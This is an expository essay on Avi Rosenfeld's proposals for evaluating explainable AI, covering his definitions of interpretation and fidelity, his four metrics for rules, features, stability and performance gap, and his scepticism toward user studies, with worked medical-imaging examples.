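# Avi Rosenfeld on objective metrics and user studies for evaluating AI explanations

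## What Rosenfeld means by a good explanation

Explainable AI (XAI) is the study of methods that let people understand why an AI system produced an output. Two such methods can give very different accounts of the same decision. Suppose a neural network flags a patch of tissue as precancerous in an image from inside a patient's oesophagus. One tool highlights the pixels that most influenced the decision. Another gives two short rules about lumps and surface texture. The rules are easier to read, but they may have little to do with what the network computed. Anyone comparing the two explanations therefore needs a way to judge which is better.

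Avi Rosenfeld, a computer scientist at the Jerusalem College of Technology (JCT), has worked on that question since the late 2010s. Broadly, he proposes scoring the explanation itself on properties that need no human judges, and he is wary of user experiments that skip this step. JCT's *Faculty Research Profile* for 2017 to 2021 lists his work on data mining, robot coordination, human-computer interaction and medical data. He is easy to confuse with Ariel Rosenfeld, whose research interests also include human-agent interaction, according to Bar-Ilan University's page *Dr. Ariel Rosenfeld*. Both have written with Sarit Kraus, a senior colleague.

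Rosenfeld develops his argument in three papers. He and Richardson surveyed the field and proposed a vocabulary for it in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019). In *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Rosenfeld proposed four numerical scores for explanations. In *An algorithm to optimize explainability using feature ensembles* (2024), Lazebnik, Bunimovich-Mendrazitsky and Rosenfeld built two measures of explainability, size and stability, into an algorithm that picks a model's inputs.

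### Ways of explaining a model

A transparent model has logic that a person can read and follow. Rosenfeld helped build one for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In *Machine Learning Creates a Simple Endoscopic Classification System that Improves Dysplasia Detection*, Sehgal, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2018) had three expert endoscopists rate videos from 40 patients, and software turned the ratings into a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether there is a nodule or an ulcer. If there is, the tree classes the tissue as dysplastic, which here means precancerous. If the surface is flat, the second question is whether the pattern of the lining is irregular. If it is, the tissue is also classed as dysplastic, and otherwise it is classed as clear. According to the paper's results section, the tree was 92% accurate, which was higher than any of the three experts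 alone. The team chose decision trees because doctors find the rules easy to understand.

A black-box model is one whose decision process people cannot follow directly. If the hospital had trained a large neural network on the same recordings, an engineer could print out all its parameters and the endoscopist still wouldn't understand how it reached its decisions. So the usual approach is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training.

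One such method is the proxy model, a simpler model built to imitate the black box. An engineer runs many images through the network, records its decisions, and trains a small decision tree to reproduce them from features an endoscopist would note down. The tree could well consist of the same two questions as before. It would then look identical to the one that Sehgal and colleagues built, but their tree makes the decision, whereas the proxy only imitates the network that does. If the network had learned to react to lamp glare that happened to fall on diseased tissue, the proxy might still give "nodule" as the reason.

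A saliency map is the coloured picture from the opening example. It is typically computed from the gradient of the network's output, which measures how much the score would change if a given pixel changed slightly. Rosenfeld and Richardson complain that such maps highlight the important parts of an input without explaining the logic, and that ordinary users often find them hard to read. A bright patch over a nodule is equally consistent with a network that responds to shape and with the glare explanation. Two popular tools, LIME and SHAP, instead estimate how much each input matters from how the prediction would change without it.

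Feature selection chooses which inputs a model uses. The three experts had also rated the pattern of blood vessels, but the tree did not need it. In a larger example from the same disease, *Development and validation of a risk prediction model to diagnose Barrett's oesophagus* (Rosenfeld, Graham and colleagues, 2020) started with 40 features from patient questionnaires. Nineteen carried some information about the diagnosis, and eight of those, including age, waist circumference and duration of heartburn, passed a further test for independent value. A logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, converted into a probability) scored 0.86 on held-back patients and 0.81 on patients from a second study, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A short list of inputs limits what any model, even a black box, can be doing, but it doesn't show how the model combines them.

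### The 2019 definitions

Everyday talk of an "explanation" runs together three things that Rosenfeld and Richardson keep apart. *L* is the learned model. *I*, the interpretation, is a representation of *L*'s logic: the tree or the saliency map, say. *E*, the explanation proper, is the user's understanding of *L*, reached by way of *I*. They write the relation as

E = I(L(R × F, T))

where *R* is the set of training records, *F* the features in each record and *T* the labels that the model learns to predict. An interpretation that draws on all of this is global and covers every outcome. A local one covers a single outcome, such as the verdict on one patient's image.

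The notation is imprecise because the equation has no term for the user, although in the accompanying text the user creates *E*. Two users will probably arrive at different *E*s from the same *I*. For example, a consultant and a medical student can study the same saliency map and come away with different ideas of the network. Separating *I* from *E* is still useful because anyone can count the rules in *I* or compare its outputs with those of *L* without recruiting participants, and Rosenfeld's later metrics depend on this.

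Two properties of *I* matter most. Explicitness is how easily the intended user can understand *I*. Fidelity, which the 2019 paper mostly calls faithfulness, is how closely the logic in *I* matches the logic in *L*. An interpretation is transparent only if it has both. The two-question tree has both when it is itself the model. As a proxy for the neural network, it is just as explicit but less faithful. The print-out of the network's parameters is perfectly faithful but has almost no explicitness.

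A justification gives the user a reason to accept a decision, and it needs no connection to *L*. "Three senior endoscopists looked at this patch and agreed" may be a good reason to take a biopsy, but it contains no information about the network. Rosenfeld and Richardson suspect that many visualisation tools are closer to justification than to interpretation, and they rank visualisation low on both fidelity and explicitness. They offer the ranking only as a guideline and make exceptions, for instance for plots that show how the average prediction changes with one feature.

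Rosenfeld and Richardson do not treat transparency as a universal requirement. They first ask why a system needs an explanation and who will read it, and they accept that in some systems an explanation doesn't help. An outside body that must confirm a system is fair needs fidelity. Someone buying shares online may gain confidence from a detailed explanation but miss the price while reading it. For an ordinary user who only needs to trust a system, a few similar past cases may be enough, even though they reveal little about the model's logic. On the 2019 account, then, a good explanation has the properties its purpose requires, and the account is useful only to the extent that those properties can be checked.

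### A shift in terms

By 2021, Rosenfeld was using "transparency" and "fidelity" as synonyms. He had compared his terms with those of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with added explanations, and concluded that what he and Richardson had called transparency is what Rudin calls fidelity.

That choice is unfortunate because it blurs the line between an explanation that is true to the model and one that is easy to read. In 2019 "fidelity" was another name for faithfulness, which is only half of transparency. If a decision tree with thousands of rules makes the decisions itself, it has complete fidelity. But it is not transparent by the 2019 definition, since nobody can take it in, and it is unclear what to call it under the 2021 usage. Rosenfeld still cares about readability. In the same paper he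 doubts that such a tree counts as explainable, and one of his four metrics penalises explanations for the number of their rules. But he then has to use a metric to bring back what he dropped from the definitions, so the 2019 distinction is safer to keep.

### One score for the whole system

Rosenfeld and Richardson also proposed comparing entire systems by scoring *L*, *I* and *E* separately. In their example of a film recommender, they score *L* on the accuracy of its predictions, *I* on explicitness, fidelity and transparency, and *E* on how users perform and whether they accept the recommendations. Standard questionnaires such as the NASA Task Load Index, which measures mental workload, help determine the score for *E*.

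Each goal *n* receives a grade between 0 and 1, written Grade_n, and an importance weight, Imp_n. The weights add up to 1. The April 2019 preprint then multiplies everything together:

Utility = (Imp_1 × Grade_1) × (Imp_2 × Grade_2) × … × (Imp_N × Grade_N)

One advantage of multiplying the grades is that it can enforce hard constraints, such as a legal requirement that a system treat ethnic groups fairly. A system that fails the requirement gets a zero for it, which makes the whole product zero. With a weighted sum, high accuracy could make up for discrimination.

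However, the weights have no effect. Rosenfeld and Richardson give no numerical example, so here is one. Suppose two systems each have two goals, say accuracy first and fidelity second.

| | Grades | Utility, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Utility, weights 0.2 and 0.8 | Weights 0.2 and 0.8 used as exponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.086 | 0.65 |
| System B | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.120 | 0.077 | 0.76 |

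Without weights, the products of the grades are 0.54 for A and 0.48 for B. Equal weights multiply both products by 0.25, and weights of 0.2 and 0.8 multiply both by 0.16. The product of the weights is the same for every candidate, so A beats B by the same ratio each time, and would still do so if the designer gave fidelity 99% of the importance.

This defeats the purpose of having weights. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect the designer to use them to find the best trade-off between goals such as transparency and accuracy, but in this formula the weights cannot affect that trade-off. With equal weights, a flawless system also scores 0.25 on two goals and about 0.004 on four, so nobody can compare utilities across systems with different lists of goals.

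Raising each grade to the power of its weight, which is how decision analysts usually define a weighted product, fixes this. B then scores higher than A, as the last column shows, and the order reverses once the weight on accuracy drops below about 0.42. A failed hard constraint still gives zero. A smaller problem would remain, because explicitness, fidelity and transparency are all goals for *I*. Transparency combines the other two, so a fault in either one counts twice.

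The flaw does not affect the definitions, and Rosenfeld does not rely on the formula afterwards. *Why, Who, What, When and How about Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (Rosenfeld and Richardson, 2020), a short conference version of the survey, omits the formula.

### The missing measure

Even a repaired formula needs grades as inputs. *L* is easy to grade because machine learning has had accepted measures of accuracy for decades. *E* can be graded with performance tests and questionnaires. Rosenfeld and Richardson admit that no accepted measure existed for *I*. They ask what the scale for explicitness or fidelity should be and on what basis anyone could fit it between 0 and 1, but leave both questions open.

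They do suggest some stopgaps. An evaluator could grade each property as present or absent, or test every method on shared tasks where the right explanation is known in advance. Another option comes from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, whose taxonomy of evaluations includes a kind that needs no human participants. The evaluator instead counts the rules in a rule list, the levels of a tree or the features a model uses. These counts are easy to compute and give some indication of explicitness, but they don't measure fidelity. The proxy tree and the real one in the Barrett's example have the same two questions, so they would get the same count.

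In 2019 Rosenfeld and Richardson had no accepted measure for *I*, and they put the need for measures of explicitness and fidelity first on their list of open problems. Many people have since tried to fill this gap. *X-SHIELD* (2024), a paper on training models to be more explainable, draws on Rosenfeld's 2021 metrics but still finds no standard method for choosing the best explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, counted more than 400 metrics in 362 sources and reduced them to 41 distinct ones.

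## The four metrics and the tradeoff between fidelity and simplicity

Rosenfeld's 2021 paper proposes four metrics, D, R, F and S, to supply the missing measures for the interpretation *I*. D compares the performance of two models, R counts rules, F counts input features, and S measures how much an explanation changes when the data change slightly. Rosenfeld intends them to work for any task and any explanation method, much as the NASA Task Load Index measures mental workload across tasks.

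Rosenfeld's running example is an imaginary company, XYZ, whose AI system looks for cancer in medical images. Radiologists are 97% successful at finding the disease and the system is 99.5% accurate. The radiologists and the system miss different cancers, so together they could in principle catch all of them. But the system gives no explanations, and the radiologists often trust it when they shouldn't. XYZ wants to know how to pick the best of several explanations, and how to tell whether the system's mistakes are concentrated in one ethnic minority.

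### D, the performance gap

D is the difference in performance, δ, between the black box and the best known transparent model for the task. If XYZ's best transparent model is 95.5% accurate, D is 0.995 − 0.955 = 0.04. Rosenfeld also considers a 99% accurate model based on constructed features, which reduces D to 0.005.

He then uses δ for a second quantity, which he writes would have to be less than 0.04 to justify the black box. This δ makes sense as a tolerance, meaning the amount of accuracy XYZ would give up to get a transparent model. It can't be the measured gap, which is exactly 0.04. Switching loses four percentage points of accuracy, so XYZ should keep the black box if it would give up only two and switch if it would give up five. Rosenfeld suggests that user studies could find the right tolerance for each task. From here on, D means only the measured gap.

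The paper also defines the gap, D, in two ways. In the overview, D compares the black box with the logic presented as its explanation. Later, D compares the black box with the best transparent model, regardless of which explanation the user sees. Under the later definition, D cannot help XYZ choose between a saliency map and a proxy tree, because neither enters the calculation and both get 0.04. Under the overview's definition, the proxy tree gets a score but the saliency map does not, because it makes no predictions and so has no accuracy to compare.

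### R and F, the size penalties

R is a penalty for each rule above a free allowance:

R = λ × (number of rules − c), or zero if the number of rules is c or less

Here λ is the penalty for each rule beyond the allowance c, which is 1 by default. If λ = 0.005 and XYZ's transparent model has five rules, it is four over the allowance, so its score falls by 0.02, from 0.955 to 0.935. An evaluator who considers five rules readable can set c = 5, and then the penalty starts at the sixth.

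Rosenfeld defends R with Occam's razor and with work by Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton on why simple rules can predict well. This defence is weak because if a simple model does predict better, its accuracy on new patients will already reflect that, so there is no need to reward it again for being short. A better reason to penalise length is that people can only take in a limited amount of information.

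The rule count, R, also doesn't reflect how long the rules are. Two rules with ten conditions each get a better R than five rules with one condition each, though most radiologists would probably prefer the five. Souza, Cicalese and colleagues note in *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* that a tree's readability depends on the depth of its leaves as well as its size.

F applies the same formula to the number of input features. It is mainly for cases where the model stays complex but the user can concentrate on a few inputs. Rosenfeld suggests c might be around 7, based on the psychologist George Miller's 1956 paper on how much people can hold in mind, but he wants further studies for each task. With c = 7 and λ = 0.005, a model with 12 inputs loses 0.025.

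An image has thousands of pixels, but Rosenfeld would count a feature constructed from them, such as an edge, as a single feature if the intended user understands it as well as an ordinary one. Without that condition, XYZ could use a neural network to compress a whole image into one "risk index" and report a single input. F only counts features, so someone has to judge whether a radiologist understands the index before F is meaningful.

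### S, the stability penalty

To compute S, the evaluator resamples the data slightly, generates the explanation again and compares the two versions:

S = λ × (1 − similarity)

Similarity runs from 0 to 1. One measure Rosenfeld suggests is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two lists share by the number that appear on either. Suppose XYZ's first explanation uses lump size, edge sharpness, density and age, and the second replaces age with texture. The lists share three features out of five, so their similarity is 0.6. With λ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.02.

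The idea comes from research on feature selection. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, call a method unstable if a small change in the data greatly changes the features it picks. Rosenfeld is concerned that an unstable choice may be overfitted, meaning it reflects accidents of one dataset.

However, the Jaccard index is biased towards long lists. Suppose XYZ has 40 candidate features and a method picks 35 of them at random. Any two such lists share at least 30 features, so their similarity is at least 0.75. The random method therefore scores higher than the careful one above, which scored 0.6. F would penalise the long lists, which is a good reason not to use S alone.

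S also provides little information about changes over time. If XYZ's hospitals buy new scanners, resampling the old images won't show whether the explanation still holds. Lazebnik and Rosenfeld later showed, in *A new definition for feature selection stability analysis* (2024), that existing stability metrics fail to capture resilience to such drift in the data.

### D as a measure of fidelity

Of the four metrics, only D bears on fidelity. Rosenfeld claims that if δ is more than trivially above zero, the explanation and the system are not the same, and the explanation is probably useless for legal, ethical or safety purposes. He also claims that if δ is zero, the two models are equivalent and designers should use the more transparent one. He is right that models with different accuracy cannot be the same. But a δ of zero does not make them equivalent, as a short calculation that is not in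 his paper shows.

Take two models that sort scans into "cancer" and "clear", with error rates e1 and e2. Since there are only two possible answers, two models that are both wrong about a scan must have given the same answer. They disagree only where one is right and the other is wrong. Disagreement is therefore lowest when their errors overlap as much as possible and highest when their errors don't overlap at all. As long as the error rates add up to no more than 1,

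|e1 − e2| ≤ share of scans on which they disagree ≤ e1 + e2

| Accuracy of the two models | D | Lowest possible disagreement | Highest possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% and 95.5% | 0.04 | 4% | 5% |
| 99.5% and 99% | 0.005 | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| 95% and 95% | 0 | 0% | 10% |

D is thus the minimum disagreement between the two models. A large D proves that an explanation is unfaithful, but an unfaithful explanation can also have a small D. This hardly matters with XYZ's own figures, because its black box is almost never wrong and the actual disagreement therefore can't be much larger than D. The range of possible disagreement widens as both models make more mistakes, and many real systems make far more mistakes than XYZ's.

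Because of this gap, an auditor who took δ = 0 as proof that the two models are equivalent could easily clear a biased system. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients belong to an ethnic minority, and that the black box and its proxy are each 95% accurate. All 50 of the black box's errors are in minority patients, so it gets half of them wrong. The proxy's 50 errors are all in the other 900. D is zero, yet the models disagree about 100 patients, and the proxy makes no errors in the minority group.

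Rosenfeld's practical advice mostly still holds. XYZ should usually prefer a transparent model that is as accurate as the black box, even if the two aren't equivalent. XYZ would still need to check how the errors are distributed across groups of patients.

Comparing the two models' outputs directly would have exposed the problem. Rosenfeld calls D similar to the disagreement measure in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), but the two measures can give completely different results. For each rule in an explanation, Lakkaraju and colleagues count the cases that fit the rule but that the black box labels differently, then add up the counts. They also report an agreement rate, the share of all cases where the explanation and the black box give the same label. In the audit example, the agreement rate is 90% even though D is zero.

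They tested their method on a neural network that diagnosed depression, using health records from about 33,000 people. Their explanations agreed with the network in about 85% of cases using an average of ten conditions per rule, while rival methods needed at least twenty. Because the explanations disagreed with the network in the other 15% or so of cases, their D could have been anything from 0 to 0.15.

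Agreement is also closer to what other researchers mean by fidelity. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018), which Rosenfeld cites, measures fidelity with ordinary accuracy scores but treats the black box's output as the correct answer.

Rosenfeld argues that using performance instead makes different types of explanation easier to compare and lets designers weigh lost fidelity against better performance. He has a point about the second benefit. If two models disagree on 5% of scans, XYZ can't tell from that figure which one is right, but it can tell from D how many correct diagnoses it would lose by switching. But D then measures the performance lost by choosing a transparent model, and XYZ would still need the agreement rate to judge an explanation of the model it has.

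Fidelity concerns the model's logic as well as its outputs, so even perfect agreement between a proxy's outputs and the model's would not establish it. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the network reacts to lamp glare. If the glare accompanies every nodule in the test images, a proxy that gives "nodule" as the reason will agree with the network every time but misidentify what the network is reacting to.

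### The rule that never finds cancer

A worthless explanation can also score best on all four metrics. Suppose that 1% of XYZ's patients have cancer, and consider the rule "never cancer". It is 99% accurate, but it misses every tumour. It is a single rule with no inputs, so R and F are zero. It stays the same however often the evaluator resamples the data, so S is zero too. D is 0.005, much better than the 0.04 of the real transparent model.

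One reply is that accuracy is the wrong measure of performance when a disease is rare. The definition of D doesn't require accuracy, and Rosenfeld lists accuracy, ROC and precision as options. He doesn't name recall, the share of actual cancers that a model finds, but it could also be used. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients have cancer and the black box makes five errors. Even if all five are missed cancers, its recall is 50%, while the rule "never cancer" has a recall of zero. D is then at least 0.5, which shows that the rule is useless.

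Recall alone has the opposite weakness. The rule "always cancer" would be as short and stable as the first rule and would have perfect recall, but it would send 990 healthy people for further tests. The area under the ROC curve handles both cases. It is the probability that a model ranks a random patient with cancer above a random healthy one, so a rule that gives everyone the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The metrics can therefore be used for rare diseases, but only if the evaluator first picks a suitable measure of performance.

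### How λ decides the tradeoff

Once R has turned rules into lost performance, a designer can weigh a short explanation against an accurate one. Suppose XYZ has two transparent trees. One has 3 rules and is 93% accurate, and the other has 12 rules and is 96% accurate. Their scores after the penalty depend on λ and c:

| λ and c | 3 rules, 93% accurate | 12 rules, 96% accurate | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
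| λ = 0.005, c = 1 | 0.920 | 0.905 | 3 rules |
| λ = 0.002, c = 1 | 0.926 | 0.938 | 12 rules |
| λ = 0.004, c = 1 | 0.922 | 0.916 | 3 rules |
| λ = 0.004, c = 5 | 0.930 | 0.932 | 12 rules |

With c = 1, the longer tree has nine more rules and is three percentage points more accurate, so the two tie when λ is 0.03 ÷ 9, or about 0.0033. The shorter tree scores better only when λ is above that value. Changing the allowance c can also reverse the order, as the last two rows show.

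With λ at 0.005, XYZ would accept five more wrong answers per 1,000 scans to remove one rule. Five per 1,000 is also the black box's entire error rate. That increase might be reasonable for a film recommender, but it looks very high for a cancer test. The metric is objective in the sense that anyone who knows λ and c will compute the same R. But choosing λ is a judgement about how much a simpler explanation is worth, and here that choice determines the result.

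Rosenfeld leaves the values of λ and c, and of the λ in S, to be set by theoretical work or user studies. In a later paper, *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues, including Rosenfeld, trained people to classify cases with decision trees and looked for the most effective subset of rules. More rules teach people more, but too many overload them. Experiments like this could help to set λ and c, at least for users who have to apply the rules themselves.

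Other methods face the same choice. LIME picks the explanation that minimises a sum, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives as

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where *f* is the black box, *g* is the simple model offered as its explanation, and π_x defines the neighbourhood of the case in question. The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* in that neighbourhood, and the second measures how complex *g* is. Lakkaraju and colleagues also combine fidelity with simplicity. They let the user set the weights or choose them by cross-validation, which means testing candidate values on held-back data, and the user also sets an upper limit on the number of rules.

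Both of these methods trade simplicity against fidelity, whereas Rosenfeld subtracts his penalties from performance. His approach works for a transparent model that makes the decisions itself, because its fidelity is already complete and the designer risks losing accuracy. A proxy, however, can score higher by being less faithful. If XYZ's black box were 95% accurate and a proxy were 97% accurate, the proxy would score higher for correcting the black box's mistakes, even though each correction would make it a less faithful account of the black box. For proxies, evaluators should instead subtract the penalty from the rate of agreement with the black box.

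Rosenfeld also suggests that researchers could build composite scores from the four metrics, but he doesn't give a formula. Adding up the penalties would cause some double counting. A proxy's accuracy is the black box's accuracy minus D, so subtracting D from the proxy's accuracy would count the same shortfall twice. R and F overlap too, since a tree with few rules usually needs few features.

### Optimising for size and stability

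In their 2024 paper, Lazebnik, Bunimovich-Mendrazitsky and Rosenfeld move from scoring explanations to building models with explainability as a goal. Their algorithm, Optimizing Feature Ensembles for Explainability (OFEE), belongs to a family of methods that combine several feature selections into one. Rosenfeld and Matanya Freiman had worked on the same idea in a 2020 workshop paper, *Explainable Feature Ensembles through Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Intersections*. In this field, a homogeneous ensemble usually runs one selection method on different samples of the data, and a heterogeneous one runs different methods on the same data.

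According to its abstract, *An algorithm to optimize explainability using feature ensembles* uses intersections of feature sets to balance explainability against performance. Suppose three methods each select from XYZ's 40 candidate features. The first selects lump size, density, age and texture, the second selects lump size, density and edge sharpness, and the third selects lump size, density and age. The intersection is lump size and density, the only features on all three lists. An intersection is never larger than the smallest list, which keeps F low. It may also be more stable, because a feature that several methods select is less likely to depend on the quirks of one. But it could drop a feature the model needs, so OFEE also has to take predictive performance into account.

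OFEE's two measures of explainability, ensemble size and stability, correspond roughly to F and S. The algorithm has no parameters to tune and adapts to the dataset and the explainability requirements. This removes some manual work, but someone still has to set the requirements.

On nine standard datasets, OFEE beat other feature selection algorithms by an average of over 8% on the size measure and over 7% on the stability measure. These results show that a designer can optimise for Rosenfeld's kind of metric in practice, but they are weaker evidence that the resulting models are easier to understand. According to the abstract, existing feature ensemble algorithms don't treat explainability as a key factor, so an algorithm designed for it had an advantage on these measures. The abstract reports no tests with human participants, and neither measure compares an explanation with the logic of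 a black box.

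## Rosenfeld's case against relying on user studies alone

Rosenfeld calls user studies the "gold standard" of XAI evaluation but argues that they can be badly flawed. His 2021 paper offers the four metrics "either on their own or in conjunction with user studies", and he believes that user studies built around the metrics are more valid than those that ignore them. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, describe him as arguing that researchers should evaluate XAI mainly with computed metrics. That description captures his emphasis but omits what he uses user studies for, such as finding suitable values for λ and c.

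Rosenfeld's wording allows a researcher to skip human participants altogether, and he gives four reasons for being wary of user studies. Explanations don't always help people. Studies that seem to show a benefit may suffer from confirmation bias. If an explanation doesn't match the model's logic, it is unclear what a study of it is testing. He also says his own metrics are free of confirmation bias.

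### Whether explanations help people

Rosenfeld disputes the assumption, often made by researchers, that better explanations lead to better decisions, citing one large study. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

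The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw a model with either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and saw either the amount that the model added for each input or only its prediction. A fifth group had no model. For each of 12 test apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. The two models gave the same predictions for all but one of the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

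People who saw the workings of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, since the model was more accurate than the participants on ordinary apartments.

The last apartment was deliberately unusual, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, or $1.05 million for the three, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's workings corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't.

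The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 750 people saw lower prices typical of the rest of the United States. In the third, 1,000 people wrote their own estimates before seeing the model, and the harm from transparency disappeared. It returned in the fourth, with 800 people, but essentially disappeared when a message warned people that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself.

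Rosenfeld summarises these findings by saying that more detailed explanations hurt performance. That is too broad, because how much they hurt people's ability to spot mistakes depended on the design of the task. The study also didn't test the post-hoc explanations he criticises. Participants saw the model's real coefficients, so the explanation was completely faithful to the model. The result therefore counts against the assumption that transparent models help people, which is awkward for Rosenfeld because he recommends them. The visible and hidden versions were the same model, so D was zero, and in that case he advises choosing the more transparent option. In the first two experiments, that option made people worse at catching the model's largest errors.

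F does better here. With an allowance of seven inputs, it penalises the eight-input model but not the two-input one. In the first two experiments, people who saw how the eight-input model worked did worst at guessing its predictions, following them and estimating prices. However, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing their data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned comparisons.

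Rosenfeld also claims that user studies don't always capture how explanations affect performance. He gives no example of such a failure, and his main evidence is a 2021 user study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that overturned a popular belief. They had registered their hypotheses before collecting data, and several turned out to be wrong. They concluded that designers should test interpretable models instead of trusting intuition. The study gives good reason to doubt that explanations help, but also to run user studies.

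### Two kinds of confirmation bias

Rosenfeld uses "confirmation bias" to mean that researchers may design a study in a way that confirms the value of a poor explanation. He cites *Designing Theory-Driven User-Centric Explainable AI* by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019), but they discuss bias in the person using the system, such as a doctor who settles on a wrong diagnosis and then looks only for evidence that supports it.

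Wang and colleagues warn that a badly designed explanation can make this worse. They suggest showing a doctor the patient's findings before the system's diagnosis, along with how common each diagnosis is. They built an intensive care diagnostic tool based on these ideas and explored it with 14 clinicians. None of this is evidence that researchers rig their studies.

The two biases can combine. A radiologist who already suspects cancer may like any explanation that mentions a lump, and a researcher may then report that approval as a success. Test cases in which the AI is wrong can expose the radiologist's bias. A study also needs a hypothesis fixed in advance and a demanding comparison group to guard against the researcher's bias.

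Shymanski and colleagues provide better evidence for Rosenfeld's worry. They object that many studies compare an explanation only with no explanation. To show why this matters, they taught people two chess tactics using practice puzzles. One group got only the recommended move. Another also got an empty explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous". A third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then solved test puzzles without help. People scored higher for using fewer moves and less time.

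| Group | Average practice score | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.119 | 0.110 |
| Empty explanation | 0.130 | 0.102 |
| Useful explanation | 0.126 | 0.129 |

During practice, the group with empty explanations did significantly better than the group with none. A researcher who compared only those two groups, and only during practice, would have judged a worthless explanation successful. Its weakness became clear on the test puzzles, where people who had received useful explanations did significantly better than those who had received empty ones.

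The experiment's evidence is limited, since only 70 people had test scores after Shymanski and colleagues removed unfinished and careless attempts. The useful explanations didn't lead to significantly higher test scores than no explanation. The team had also predicted that any explanation would please people more than none, but this didn't happen. They suggest that the interface annoyed people by blurring the board whenever an explanation appeared.

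Even so, the remedy for the weak comparison was a better user study. Rosenfeld's metrics would have been poor at detecting the empty explanation. If the assistant repeated it for every move, the explanation would get perfect scores on R and S, as the rule "never cancer" did.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rosenfeld takes one argument from Cynthia Rudin. If a post-hoc explanation uses different logic from the black box, it is unclear what a user study of that explanation evaluates. If the logic is the same, the explanation could replace the black box as the model.

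Usually, the answer to the second question is that designers should do just that. The first question is harder, but it can be answered when the purpose is to help someone decide. Suppose a network misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. Its saliency map doesn't reveal its logic, but radiologists take a second look whenever the brightest patch falls outside the organ. This happens on 60 scans, including 20 that the network misread. If the radiologists read all 60 correctly, errors fall from 50 to 30. A study of the map would test whether it helps people know when to overrule the network, and in this example it does.

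This doesn't settle whether XYZ should keep the network. A fair study would add a group of radiologists who use the best transparent model instead. If that group made only 25 errors, XYZ would do better to follow Rudin's advice, even though the map helps.

Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI goes further in separating explanations from the model's own process. In a talk reported by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) in *Explainability in Focus*, he defined an explanation as a well-founded argument for a conclusion, whether or not the system reached the conclusion that way. A user can check the argument's facts and reasoning. This is closer to what Rosenfeld and Richardson call a justification. It could help a doctor judge a diagnosis, but it wouldn't show an auditor whether the system had used the patient's ethnicity.

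Rosenfeld makes a similar distinction. He thinks an explanation used for legal, ethical or safety purposes usually either meets the requirement or doesn't, and one without fidelity gives no basis for calling a system safe or unbiased. The dilemma is strongest in these cases. If 200 patients say an explanation convinced them that a system was fair, an auditor learns what the patients think but nothing about the system.

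For decision support, Rosenfeld accepts that evaluators must consider how well the person and the AI perform together. He admits that it is tempting to accept less faithful explanations here and judge them by user studies, yet he resists because a good result might come from confirmation bias instead of the explanation. But researchers can test for this by randomly assigning people to a real explanation or an empty one. If only the real one improves decisions, its content must have made the difference. The measured benefit would be real even if the explanation had low fidelity, though low fidelity would still be a reason to worry about cases outside the study, such as patients from a new hospital.

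### Whether the metrics are free of bias

Rosenfeld writes that his metrics "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias" because they don't depend on the task or the explanation method. This is too strong, because researchers still choose what to compute, even if there are no participants to tell them what they want to hear.

D depends on which transparent models the researcher tries. XYZ's gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.005 with the model based on constructed features, so a developer who wants to keep the black box can stop searching early and report the larger gap. A developer can also influence R, because the choice of λ can decide which of two trees scores better. With three plausible choices each for λ, c and the comparison model, a developer has 27 ways to report D and R, and can publish the most flattering.

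A score's design can also favour one kind of method. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, used four tools to explain why a neural network had predicted diabetes for one person. SHAP treated the person's body mass index as evidence against diabetes, while another tool, Integrated Gradients, treated it as evidence for it. A common way to choose between such explanations is to alter the inputs each tool identifies as important and see how much the prediction changes. But many tools also identify important inputs by altering them, or by measuring how the prediction would respond. Rawal and colleagues warn that the test may simply favour tools that share its assumptions.

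Their warning applies to any claim that a score is neutral because it needs no participants, though they were not examining Rosenfeld's four metrics. R, for instance, gives better scores to methods that produce short lists of rules, whether or not those lists help anyone.

The metrics do offer an easy way to catch bias. Anyone with the model and the data can recompute R with another λ or add a stronger comparison model to D, whereas repeating an experiment with 1,000 people is slow and expensive. Researchers could make the metrics more trustworthy by adopting a practice from good user studies and fixing their settings before they see any scores. They could also report the range of λ over which their preferred explanation scores best.

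### What a user study measures

Part of the disagreement comes from the term "user study", which covers at least three kinds of measurement. A researcher can ask whether people like an explanation, test them on a simplified task such as predicting the AI's output, or measure how well they do the real job.

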